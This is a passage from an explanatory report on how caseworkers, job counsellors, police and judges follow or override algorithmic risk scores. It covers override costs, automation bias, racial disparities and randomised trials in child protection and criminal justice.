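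Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. The only interviewee who showed it said that if the tool raised five flags on a child she knew and had no concerns about, she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects this was caution more than trust in the tool. No interviewee described closing a case against their own judgment because of a low score.

### Who feels free to disagree

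Snow found no clear link between how people used a tool and their sex, age or experience, but with 13 interviews the study could easily have missed one. Emily Bosk did find differences by race and sex, which depended on the agency. Her *Iron Cage or Paper Cage?* (2021) compares child welfare workers who used the same standardised tool under different policies. In a tightly controlled agency, workers whose race and sex gave them higher status reported subverting the tool, while lower-status workers in the same job described following the rules. Where the agency had adopted the tool only for show, all the workers felt free to decide as they liked.

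If these accounts are accurate, a strict policy may standardise some workers' decisions and not others'. A family's chance of an exception could then depend on whether its caseworker feels secure enough to make one. This would be hard to see in an agency's overall figures, because the agency would record departures from a tool in 20 percent of cases whether all staff departed from it equally often or half never did and the other half did so in 40 percent of cases. What workers say about breaking rules may also differ from what they do, since some might enjoy describing themselves as rebels and others might find it risky to admit to it.

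### One score of 19, read three ways

Suppose a neighbour reports that Maya, who is ten, is alone in a flat until eight o'clock two evenings a week. Her score is 19, and county policy is to investigate cases that score 18 or more. There are six earlier reports about the family, and the call screener suspects that Maya's father made them all during a custody dispute.

If staff treat the policy as a rule, they investigate regardless of the dispute, so the call screener has no reason to find out who made the earlier reports.

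If staff treat the policy as a presumption, they investigate unless they have a good enough reason not to. A suspicion about the father probably isn't enough, but old files showing that he made all six reports and that investigators found nothing might be. How much the score of 19 matters depends on how good the reason has to be. If a supervisor accepts any reason, the presumption only adds paperwork.

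If the score is one factor in a standard, staff ask whether Maya is in enough danger to justify an investigation and treat the score of 19 as part of the evidence.

| What staff know | 19 as a rule | 19 as a presumption | 19 as one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| They suspect the father made the earlier reports | Investigate | Investigate | Could reasonably go either way |
| Files show he made all six, and investigators found nothing | Investigate | Close, with written reasons | Probably close |
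| The files show the same, but Maya is also looking after a baby | Investigate | Investigate | Investigate |

Only the first two situations show how staff regard the score. In Douglas County, the score was officially one factor for caseworkers to consider, but they gave reasons when they closed referrals that scored 19, as they would if the score were a presumption. A supervisor could overturn a closure in a second review, and one team worried that this might happen because of the score. Even so, the score hardly ever changed the result, which makes it difficult to call it a factor.

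Using the score properly as one factor is hard, because staff may count the six reports twice, once when they read them and once through the 19. Suppose that 30 of every 100 families with a score of 19 lose a child to foster care within two years. Suppose also that custody disputes explain the high scores of 20 of the 100, and that only two of those 20 lose a child. The risk for a family like Maya's is then 10 percent, while for the other 80 families it is 35 percent. A call screener would be right to discount the score because of the dispute, but she has no way of knowing that two in 20 such families lose a child, rather than eight. The county could find out from its records if staff noted every suspected custody dispute.

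## When caseworkers override the tool and when they follow it

If Maya's call screener wants to close the report despite the score of 19, somebody has to override the tool, which means recording a decision that departs from its recommendation. Agencies usually present this power as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes. But staff often leave a tool's result unchanged even when they disagree with it, partly because overriding it has downsides for them.

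### What an override costs

An override procedure can have up to four steps.

| Step | What the worker does | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | Picks a reason from a fixed list | Seconds, unless her reason is missing from the list |
| Written justification | Explains the decision in her own words | Minutes that she could spend on the next person |
| Supervisor's approval | Persuades her manager | A delay, and some of the manager's patience |
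| Log | Nothing, because the software records the change | Her name stays beside the decision if it turns out badly |

Requiring written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides also gives the agency information. If 40 of a county's 100 overrides in a year carry the code "custody dispute", the county knows to check how its score handles those cases. If the list has no such code, screeners will pick "other" and the county won't see the pattern. Green says researchers still need to evaluate the effects of both requirements.

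The log takes no effort, but it may discourage staff from overriding more than the other steps do. Suppose a worker is 70 percent sure the tool is wrong about a family. A mistake would cause her ten units of trouble if she had overridden the tool, but only two if she had followed it. On average, overriding would cause her 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of trouble and following would cause her 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If she considered only her own trouble, she would follow the tool unless she was more than 83 percent sure it was wrong.

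### Saving overrides for later

Managers tolerate only so many overrides and free places are limited, so an override today can make one harder next week. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A caseworker faces *T* rounds of decisions and may override the default at most *K* times. In each round, two homeless households need the same place, and the default gives it to the more vulnerable one. The caseworker can see how much each household would benefit. Overriding brings a gain only if the less vulnerable household would benefit more, and the gain is the difference between the two benefits. If vulnerability and benefit are unrelated, a gain is possible in half of the rounds.

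A caseworker who wants the largest total benefit should override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. Let *V*(*τ*, *k*) be the best total she can expect with *τ* rounds left, including the present one, and *k* overrides in hand. The threshold is:

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

This is what she can expect from the later rounds if she keeps the override, minus what she can expect from them if she uses it now.

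The smallest interesting case has two rounds and one override. Suppose a gain is possible in half the rounds, and possible gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Small gains are common and large ones rare, and the chance that a possible gain exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*).

An override saved for the second round is worth 0.5 on average, because there is a one-in-two chance of a gain and the average gain is 1. The caseworker should therefore override in the first round only for a gain of at least 0.5. When a gain is possible, it is that large about 61 percent of the time, so she overrides in the first round about 30 percent of the time, with an average gain of 1.5. In the other 70 percent of cases, she keeps an override worth 0.5. Her expected total is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.80.

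A caseworker who overrode at the first opportunity would have an expected gain of 0.75, and one with no limit would have an expected gain of 1.0. Good timing therefore recovers only about a fifth of the gain lost to the limit. Even someone who knew both gains in advance would expect no more than 0.875. In this small case, at least, the number of overrides allowed matters more than how well the caseworker times them.

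The same assumptions give these thresholds for slightly longer problems:

| Rounds left | Overrides left | Smallest gain worth an override | Chance of overriding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any gain | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 41% |

If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold in the two-round case would rise from 0.5 to 5, but the chance of a gain above it would still be 0.30. Pokharel and colleagues proved that this chance stays the same for any number of rounds and overrides, as long as the change only shifts or stretches the distribution of gains. How often an ideal caseworker overrides therefore depends on the shape of the distribution rather than the size of the gains.

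The important feature of the distribution's shape is how often very large gains occur. In two examples with the same average benefit of 1, the caseworker should override for any gain above 0.37 when very large gains are rare, but wait for a gain above 0.58 when they are more common. In an extreme example, where nearly all the benefit comes from a few exceptional households, she overrides in the first round less than 1 percent of the time. So a low override rate doesn't show that staff think little is at stake, because they may be waiting for a disaster they can prevent.

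The model assumes that the caseworker knows the gain exactly, that gains in different rounds are unrelated, and that the limit is fixed, whereas real limits are softer. Pokharel and colleagues think that a caseworker with only a rough idea of the gain could still use a threshold based on the gain she expects. The model also assumes that her overrides help, so an agency can't use it to find out whether they do.

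### Departures from an unwritten routine

Testing whether real caseworkers ration their overrides requires records of both a default and the departures from it. St. Louis has records of placements in homelessness services, but its caseworkers had no formula to depart from until 2014. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) therefore reconstructed the caseworkers' routine. They trained decision trees, each a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions, to predict where caseworkers usually sent a household, and counted every mismatch as a use of discretion.

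Of 12,546 placements, 3,065 (about 24 percent) did not match. One rule the trees recovered was to offer transitional housing, which is scarcer and more intensive than an emergency shelter, to households with a monthly income of $666.50 or less and a male head who was under 23 or had called the hotline before.

A more complex model predicted the placements much better than the short tree. For emergency shelter, it scored 0.95 against the tree's 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the mismatches therefore followed patterns too complicated for four questions to capture. Pokharel and colleagues take this as a sign that caseworkers were consistent, and say it should ease worries about procedural justice. But a caseworker who always favoured men would also be predictable, and the recovered rules did depend on sex.

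The study then examined 688 households that got transitional housing when the trees would have sent them to a shelter, and 749 that got a shelter when the trees would have given them transitional housing. Both groups were less vulnerable than random groups of the same size from the same pool. Transitional housing reduced the first group's estimated chance of becoming homeless again by an unusually large amount. The second group did not lose an unusually large benefit by going to a shelter instead.

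This is roughly how the caseworker in the model behaves, although the benefits are statistical estimates and the researchers had to reconstruct the vulnerability scores. The caseworkers' motives are also unclear. Funders judged agencies partly on whether households stayed out of homelessness, so a caseworker thinking of her agency's results might have made similar choices.

The 2026 paper used the trees to examine when caseworkers departed from the routine. When the trees predicted transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter instead if more households than usual had left transitional housing the week before. The odds of this downgrade fell by 19 percent for each standard deviation increase (4.4 households) in those departures. They rose by 16 percent for each standard deviation increase in the previous week's departures from shelters. In the model,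 a vacant place makes an override easier and so lowers the threshold for one.

A simpler explanation is that when transitional housing is full, caseworkers have no choice but to send people to a shelter. Pokharel and colleagues concede that the pattern fits both their model and the general idea that discretion responds to scarcity, and they call it a consistency check.

Caseworkers also departed from the tool more often on Mondays, when the odds were 24 percent higher than from Tuesday to Friday, and in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. The authors suggest that caseworkers override early when few cases offer extreme gains, because they then have little reason to wait. Their examples give this explanation limited support, because nearly all the distributions of gains they tried in the two-round case made the caseworker more willing to override in the second round. In the one exception,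 she took 69 percent of the possible gains in the first round and 66 percent in the second. Households that had waited over the weekend might also be in worse shape by Monday, and the authors say their data can't rule this out.

The number of "overrides" also depends on the size of the decision tree. The share of placements counted as overrides fell from 23.4 percent with two-question trees to 19.7 percent with six-question trees, and the upgrade rate alone fell from 16.2 to 9.4 percent. The main timing results hardly changed, but nobody can say what share of the overrides were errors by the tree. The St. Louis caseworkers were departing from their colleagues' habits, and these departures required no memo and were not logged.

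### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance" based on 24 questions, and staff could override the result. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. About two-thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which offered the widest range of help. Roughly a third were placed in the third profile, where they were offered almost nothing in practice and could not appeal.

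Counsellors were allowed to change the profile. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, 49.3 percent of them had done so at least once, but they changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles.

The procedure helps to explain why, because a counsellor had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change. In December 2014 counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, and the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. A justification that took three minutes would have lengthened that interview by more than half.

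Jędrzej Niklas gives similar reasons in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Staff lacked time, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Niklas had worked on an earlier report for Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation. That report drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and it recommended a right to appeal against the profile.

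Official guidance also defined the button's purpose narrowly. Training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a "discrepancy" between a person's attitude and answers. Counsellors therefore had clear permission to intervene when they suspected cheating, but less support for doing so when they thought the formula was wrong.

The low override rate doesn't mean that staff trusted the tool. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Counsellors could also influence the other 99.4 percent of cases, because they controlled most of the answers. For instance, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought that employers were rejecting a person for having no address. Some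 counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score would have been. The override statistics include such cases only if the counsellor also pressed the override button.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, concluded from interviews, documents and statistics that staff's reluctance to override the algorithm depended on context, and that they also worked around it without openly correcting it. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was effectively final in some offices and one part of a broader assessment in others. Every office used the same software, so the differences must have had other causes, such as local managers or workloads. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on staff into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

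The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the tool used.

### An override that works in one direction

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers answer a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level, which determines what protection the police provide. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Spanish organisation Eticas, reports that they kept the software's level in 95 percent of cases. A revised version, VioGén 2, replaced the system in January 2025 and dropped the lowest level, "unappreciated" risk.

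Letting officers raise the risk level but not lower it makes sense if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who turns out not to need it. But officers then can't correct a level that is too high, and patrols are limited. If officers raised the level for many women, those at the greatest risk might get less protection.

As in Poland, a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. Officers may have accepted the level in 95 percent of cases because they believed it was right, or they may have accepted it without much thought.

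### Experiments on deference

Experiments can separate these possibilities because researchers decide what advice people see. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a personnel decision about teachers at a school. Some saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others saw an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Both groups also saw other evidence that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. If people have automation bias, more of them should follow the algorithm than the expert.

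They didn't in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. Participants did this, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm harmed many families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study has no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal.

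These results show that people did not defer more to a computer than to an expert, but they don't show how much people defer to advice in general. The participants also had no caseload, no supervisor and no log. If staff in real agencies follow tools mainly because overriding them takes time and draws scrutiny, an experiment without those pressures should find little deference, as this one did.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

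Many laws and official guidelines require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Green collected 41 such documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessment tools. He found three approaches to human oversight in them.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | The European Union's data protection regulation |
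| Stress that staff keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's documents on its screening tool |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green argues that all three rely on an ability that people mostly lack. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without looking at it. Where staff have discretion, they tend to use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk assessments that recommend release, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

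None of the documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely. Together they suggest that staff should be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green reports that explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training doesn't eliminate automation bias, and people shown a risk score give more weight to risk without noticing. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

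Green thinks that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts the blame to the person using it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs many overrides or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

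In Green's evidence, the London officers accepted too much and the judges departed too often in the wrong direction, so people don't simply defer. Many of the studies he cites are laboratory experiments in which people try to beat an algorithm at the prediction it was built to make, whereas a call screener who has just heard why a caller is worried about a relative's visits to a child knows something that the Allegheny score leaves out. Green cites the evaluation there, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he treats whether human oversight can be improved as an open question.

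He considers it a promising improvement to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Douglas County's teams did this, and they rarely changed their minds afterwards. This arrangement protects staff from deferring too much, but it may also leave the tool with very little influence.

### What separates following from departing

Staff in several of the agencies described so far departed from their tools, so it is useful to ask what was different about the agencies where staff followed theirs.

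| Setting | What staff knew besides the tool's result | What an open departure required | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | The new report and the family's history | No particular procedure, though a supervisor might reverse the decision | Mostly kept their own view |
| Allegheny County | Often a conversation with the caller | For scores of 18 or more, a supervisor's recorded reasons | Overrode some high scores |
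| Polish job centres | An interview of about five minutes | A typed justification in a log that the ministry could read | Changed 0.58 percent of profiles |
| Wisconsin foster payments | Regular contact with the child's carers | Impossible within the formula | Changed the ratings |

Whether caseworkers override the tool seems to depend mostly on how much time and independent information they have. A counsellor who has spent five minutes with somebody has little basis for contradicting the tool, even if she suspects it is wrong, while a team that has discussed a family for several minutes has already formed an opinion it can defend.

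The difficulty of overriding a tool also affects how caseworkers disagree with it, as well as how often. Where an open override is difficult or impossible but staff control the inputs, they can change the entries instead, as in Wisconsin and in some Polish offices. An agency that demands longer justifications for overrides may therefore see fewer of them but get less accurate data. Staff who control neither the inputs nor the result may simply comply. Some of the Allegheny workers whom Kawakami and colleagues studied sometimes did so against their own judgment, under pressure from the organisation.

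Job security probably also affects whether caseworkers follow the tool, since in Emily Bosk's comparison the workers who described following it were the lower-status ones in the strict agency.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the agencies differ in many ways and no study here varied the conditions separately. Poland could have dropped the typed justification in half of its offices for a few months to test whether it deterred caseworkers from overriding the tool. If the override rate in those offices had stayed near 0.58 percent, lack of time and knowledge would have been the better explanation.

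Staff also seem readier to depart from a tool when that looks like the cautious choice. American judges detained people whom the tool would have released. In Douglas County, a high score changed two decisions, both towards investigation. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone risks a mistake that may be reported in the newspapers, but will rarely hear about having detained a harmless person. Staff don't always take the cautious option, though. The Douglas County teams also closed several referrals with scores of 19. They had read the reports, had reasons that their colleagues accepted, and didn't have to fill in a form.

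## Whether caseworkers' judgment improves decisions

A team that closes a report with a score of 19 may have corrected the tool's mistake or made a mistake itself. We can't tell from the number of overrides which is more common. Overrides, like departures from the foster-care points table, raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct an error.

Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and staff override it in 20. If the tool was wrong in 12 of those 20, the overrides raise the number of right decisions to 84. If it was wrong in only 8, they lower the number to 76.

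| Tool errors among the 20 overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the average if staff chose at random) | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 84 |

Caseworkers can be twice as good as chance at spotting a tool's mistakes and still make decisions worse overall. Evidence that they recognise errors better than chance is therefore not enough to show that their overrides help.

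The table gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose the 8 corrected errors were cases where the tool would have missed a child in danger, and the 12 new errors were needless visits. An agency that considers a missed danger five times as bad as a needless visit would count 40 units of harm avoided and 12 added, even though accuracy fell.

### Why agencies can't simply count the errors

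An agency learns what is happening in a home mostly by sending somebody there. If staff close ten reports that the tool ranked as high-risk, nobody visits those families. Two of the families may be reported again within two months, which could mean that staff misjudged both cases or that both families have hostile neighbours. The other eight may include a child in danger whom nobody reported again. When staff instead investigate a report that the tool scored as low-risk, the agency finds out what was happening in the home.

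The decision to investigate can also change the outcome. An investigation makes a removal more likely, as one Allegheny call screener noticed. But an investigation that leads to useful help may prevent a removal, making a good decision look like a false alarm.

In their evaluation for Allegheny County, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The American advocacy group NCCPR (2019) objected to treating a case "opened for services" as a success, because this means only that a caseworker found the allegation justified. On that measure, the agency's own staff judge whether the agency was right.

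The predicted event may also differ from what the agency cares about. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes the riskiest cases from those where intervening would make the most difference. Suppose one child has a 40 percent chance of serious harm, which an investigation would reduce only to 38 percent because the family already receives every available service. Another child has a 20 percent chance, which an investigation would reduce to 5 percent. A caseworker with time for one investigation should choose the second child, but an evaluation based on the risk ranking would count that choice as an error.

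### A fault that produced wrong scores

Researchers can't ethically show call screeners false scores for real children, but screeners in Allegheny County saw some because of a software fault. After the county introduced its screening tool, database queries sometimes returned zeros for parts of a family's history, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals up to December 2017, excluding those that staff had to investigate.

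Call screeners had been taking the tool into account. Among children whose correct score meant that closing the report required a supervisor's approval, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

But staff did not follow wrong scores blindly. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the first group received services after the investigation, compared with 15 percent of the second. Staff investigated 66 percent of all the cases where the screen showed a mandatory screen-in, and 57 percent of those where it did so by mistake.

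The fault did not affect cases at random, which weakens the study as an experiment. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that other facts about a case partly predicted whether its score would be wrong. It also found that cases with scores that were too low had about 70 percent higher odds of investigation than correctly scored cases with the same correct score. Those families were probably in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated, since there is no obvious reason a misleadingly low score would make staff more worried.

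Staff could also still read the correct history in the county's database, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced screeners notice when a score doesn't fit the file, but much weaker evidence on whether they could improve on a score that used all the right records.

The later version also found signs of automation bias where overriding was hardest. When the tool wrongly displayed a mandatory screen-in, the odds of an investigation more than doubled, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 41 cases.

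### Racial gaps with and without staff

About half of Allegheny County's referrals involve a Black child, but only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the tool had made the screening decisions alone. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

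On the new data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the tool-only rule investigates every child labelled high-risk, which is 58 percent of children, while staff investigated about 47 percent. But the extra investigations don't fully explain the difference, because the later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* held the number of investigations constant and still found a wider gap for the tool alone.

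The new data also reversed a result on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent, but after the correction staff were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate. They also doubted the measure itself, comparing it to judging a player on "a game they are not actually playing", because staff were not trying to predict the same events as the tool.

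Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, objected that comparing staff with a tool deciding alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. The racial gap in screening rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards.

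The table gives the gap in percentage points for all three analyses. The analyses cover different years and define the groups differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later version | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

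It is therefore possible both that staff reduced the tool's disparities and that the tool reduced the staff's. The evidence that staff reduced the tool's disparities is more consistent. The evidence for the tool's effect on staff depends on the period studied, since only the analysis that goes back to 2010 finds a clear improvement. In that analysis, the gap dropped sharply when the tool arrived and later widened again, except among the highest-scoring referrals.

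A narrower gap could still harm children if staff achieved it by ignoring danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked how often the authorities removed a child within six months of staff closing a report. Such removals fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals involving white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. These are comparisons over time, so something other than the tool may have contributed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had built the tool under contract to the county, according to a disclosure in a 2023 draft of the paper (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023).

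### Randomised trials in child protection

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because chance decides which families' scores staff can see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals, and about 170 workers served on the screening teams. The tool was similar to Douglas County's, and staff could ignore it. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment.

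Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state to avoid relying on the agency's own judgment. They built an index of harm from six measures linked to maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits. Access to the score lowered the index by a small average of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme harm fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 percent.

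The main result is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, and a simple count of the relevant hospital visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). They found no significant effect on later reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect most plausible effects on removals.

Staff achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they saw it, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. But they seemed to choose better among the reports. When the team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent otherwise, and children whose reports the team closed went on to suffer somewhat less harm.

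Notes from the meetings suggest a reason, since teams with the score more often mentioned who had custody, the other children in the home, and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's past, so staff could give more attention to what had changed. But they can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked just as well.

The trial compared staff who had the score with staff who didn't, so it gives stronger evidence that the score helped staff than that staff improved on the score. To test whether staff improved on it, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the tool, staff using the score did better under realistic conditions, but the difference was within the margin of error.

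They also examined whether staff should have been required to investigate the children with the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but whose reports the team closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it, so a mandatory rule would have added little benefit.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) ran the trial in Douglas County that also produced the meeting transcripts. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but was too small to detect effects on children. Eiermann and colleagues, who include Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, call its impact modest.

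The design explains much of the difference between the two trials. Douglas County randomised teams by day, so a family in the comparison group in March could have its score shown to a team in May. If half of the teams had the tool, a family reported three times had only a one-in-eight chance of never having its score seen. The comparison therefore weakened over time as more families in the comparison group had their scores seen. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

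The results also conflict less than they seem to. Staff in neither county started investigating high-scoring children more often, so anyone who measured only whether staff followed the score would think the effect was modest. Grimon and Mills found that the benefit came from which children staff chose to investigate, and they needed hospital records to see it.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western US county where a technical quirk let teams see an algorithm's risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones. The effects were small and faded over time.

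*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a predictive risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Staff responded to high scores, and foster placements and services increased for the children at the highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, with no sign that racial disparities widened. Some of the fall in reports may reflect the placements, because a child who no longer lives with her parents is less likely to be the subject of a new report about them.

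### Judges and risk scores

Judges often have aims that risk scores don't measure. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but this did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason reoffending did not clearly fall is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This leniency was a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime, but in many cases it was not if a sentence should also reflect how blameworthy someone is.

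*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have been worse. The trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how much judges differ. Many judges used a pretrial tool in Kentucky. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports Alex Albright's (2019) finding that they overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more, which widened the racial gap further.

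Officials largely ignore some tools, which leaves few overrides to judge as good or bad. Dasha Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool. She attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local habits, poor communication with judges, and changes the sentencing commission made to the tool after years of opposition.

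### What makes an override worth having

The best argument for discretion is that caseworkers know things the tool doesn't. In the Colorado trial, as in Douglas County, the score didn't cover the new report. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour helped, because staff knew what the score left out and where their own judgment was needed. Almost all the reduction in harm came from harder cases, in which the notes recorded uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital for a relevant problem.

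The best argument against discretion is that staff differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the child. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 Allegheny call screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after the tool arrived. Several had large racial gaps in their decisions beforehand. Other screeners' smaller gaps did not help the families whose calls went to these screeners. After the tool arrived, the screeners became more alike, and the overall gap narrowed most, by 6 points, among referrals that the county investigates unless a supervisor objects.

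These findings suggest looking at what a caseworker knows when she departs from the score, rather than always trusting staff or always trusting the tool. If she adjusts for information the score already reflects, she counts it twice, so she needs information that is missing from the tool's records, such as a call about a relative who moved in last week.

The information must also change what the agency should do. In the Colorado county, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. A team that knows what the last investigator found, and that the family is already getting help, has reason to think another visit would add little, even if the score is a good forecast. A screener's impression that a mother sounded evasive on the phone is new information too, but nobody knows whether it predicts anything, and it may depend on the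 mother's accent or her fear of the agency.

Knowing a relevant fact, such as the custody dispute in Maya's case, isn't enough for a caseworker to know how much to adjust. If two of 20 such families would lose a child to foster care and the call screener closes all 20 reports, she spares 18 families an investigation and misses two children. Closing them all is a good policy if the county would accept at most nine needless investigations to avoid missing one child. If eight of the 20 would lose a child, she spares 12 families and misses eight children, and few counties would accept that.

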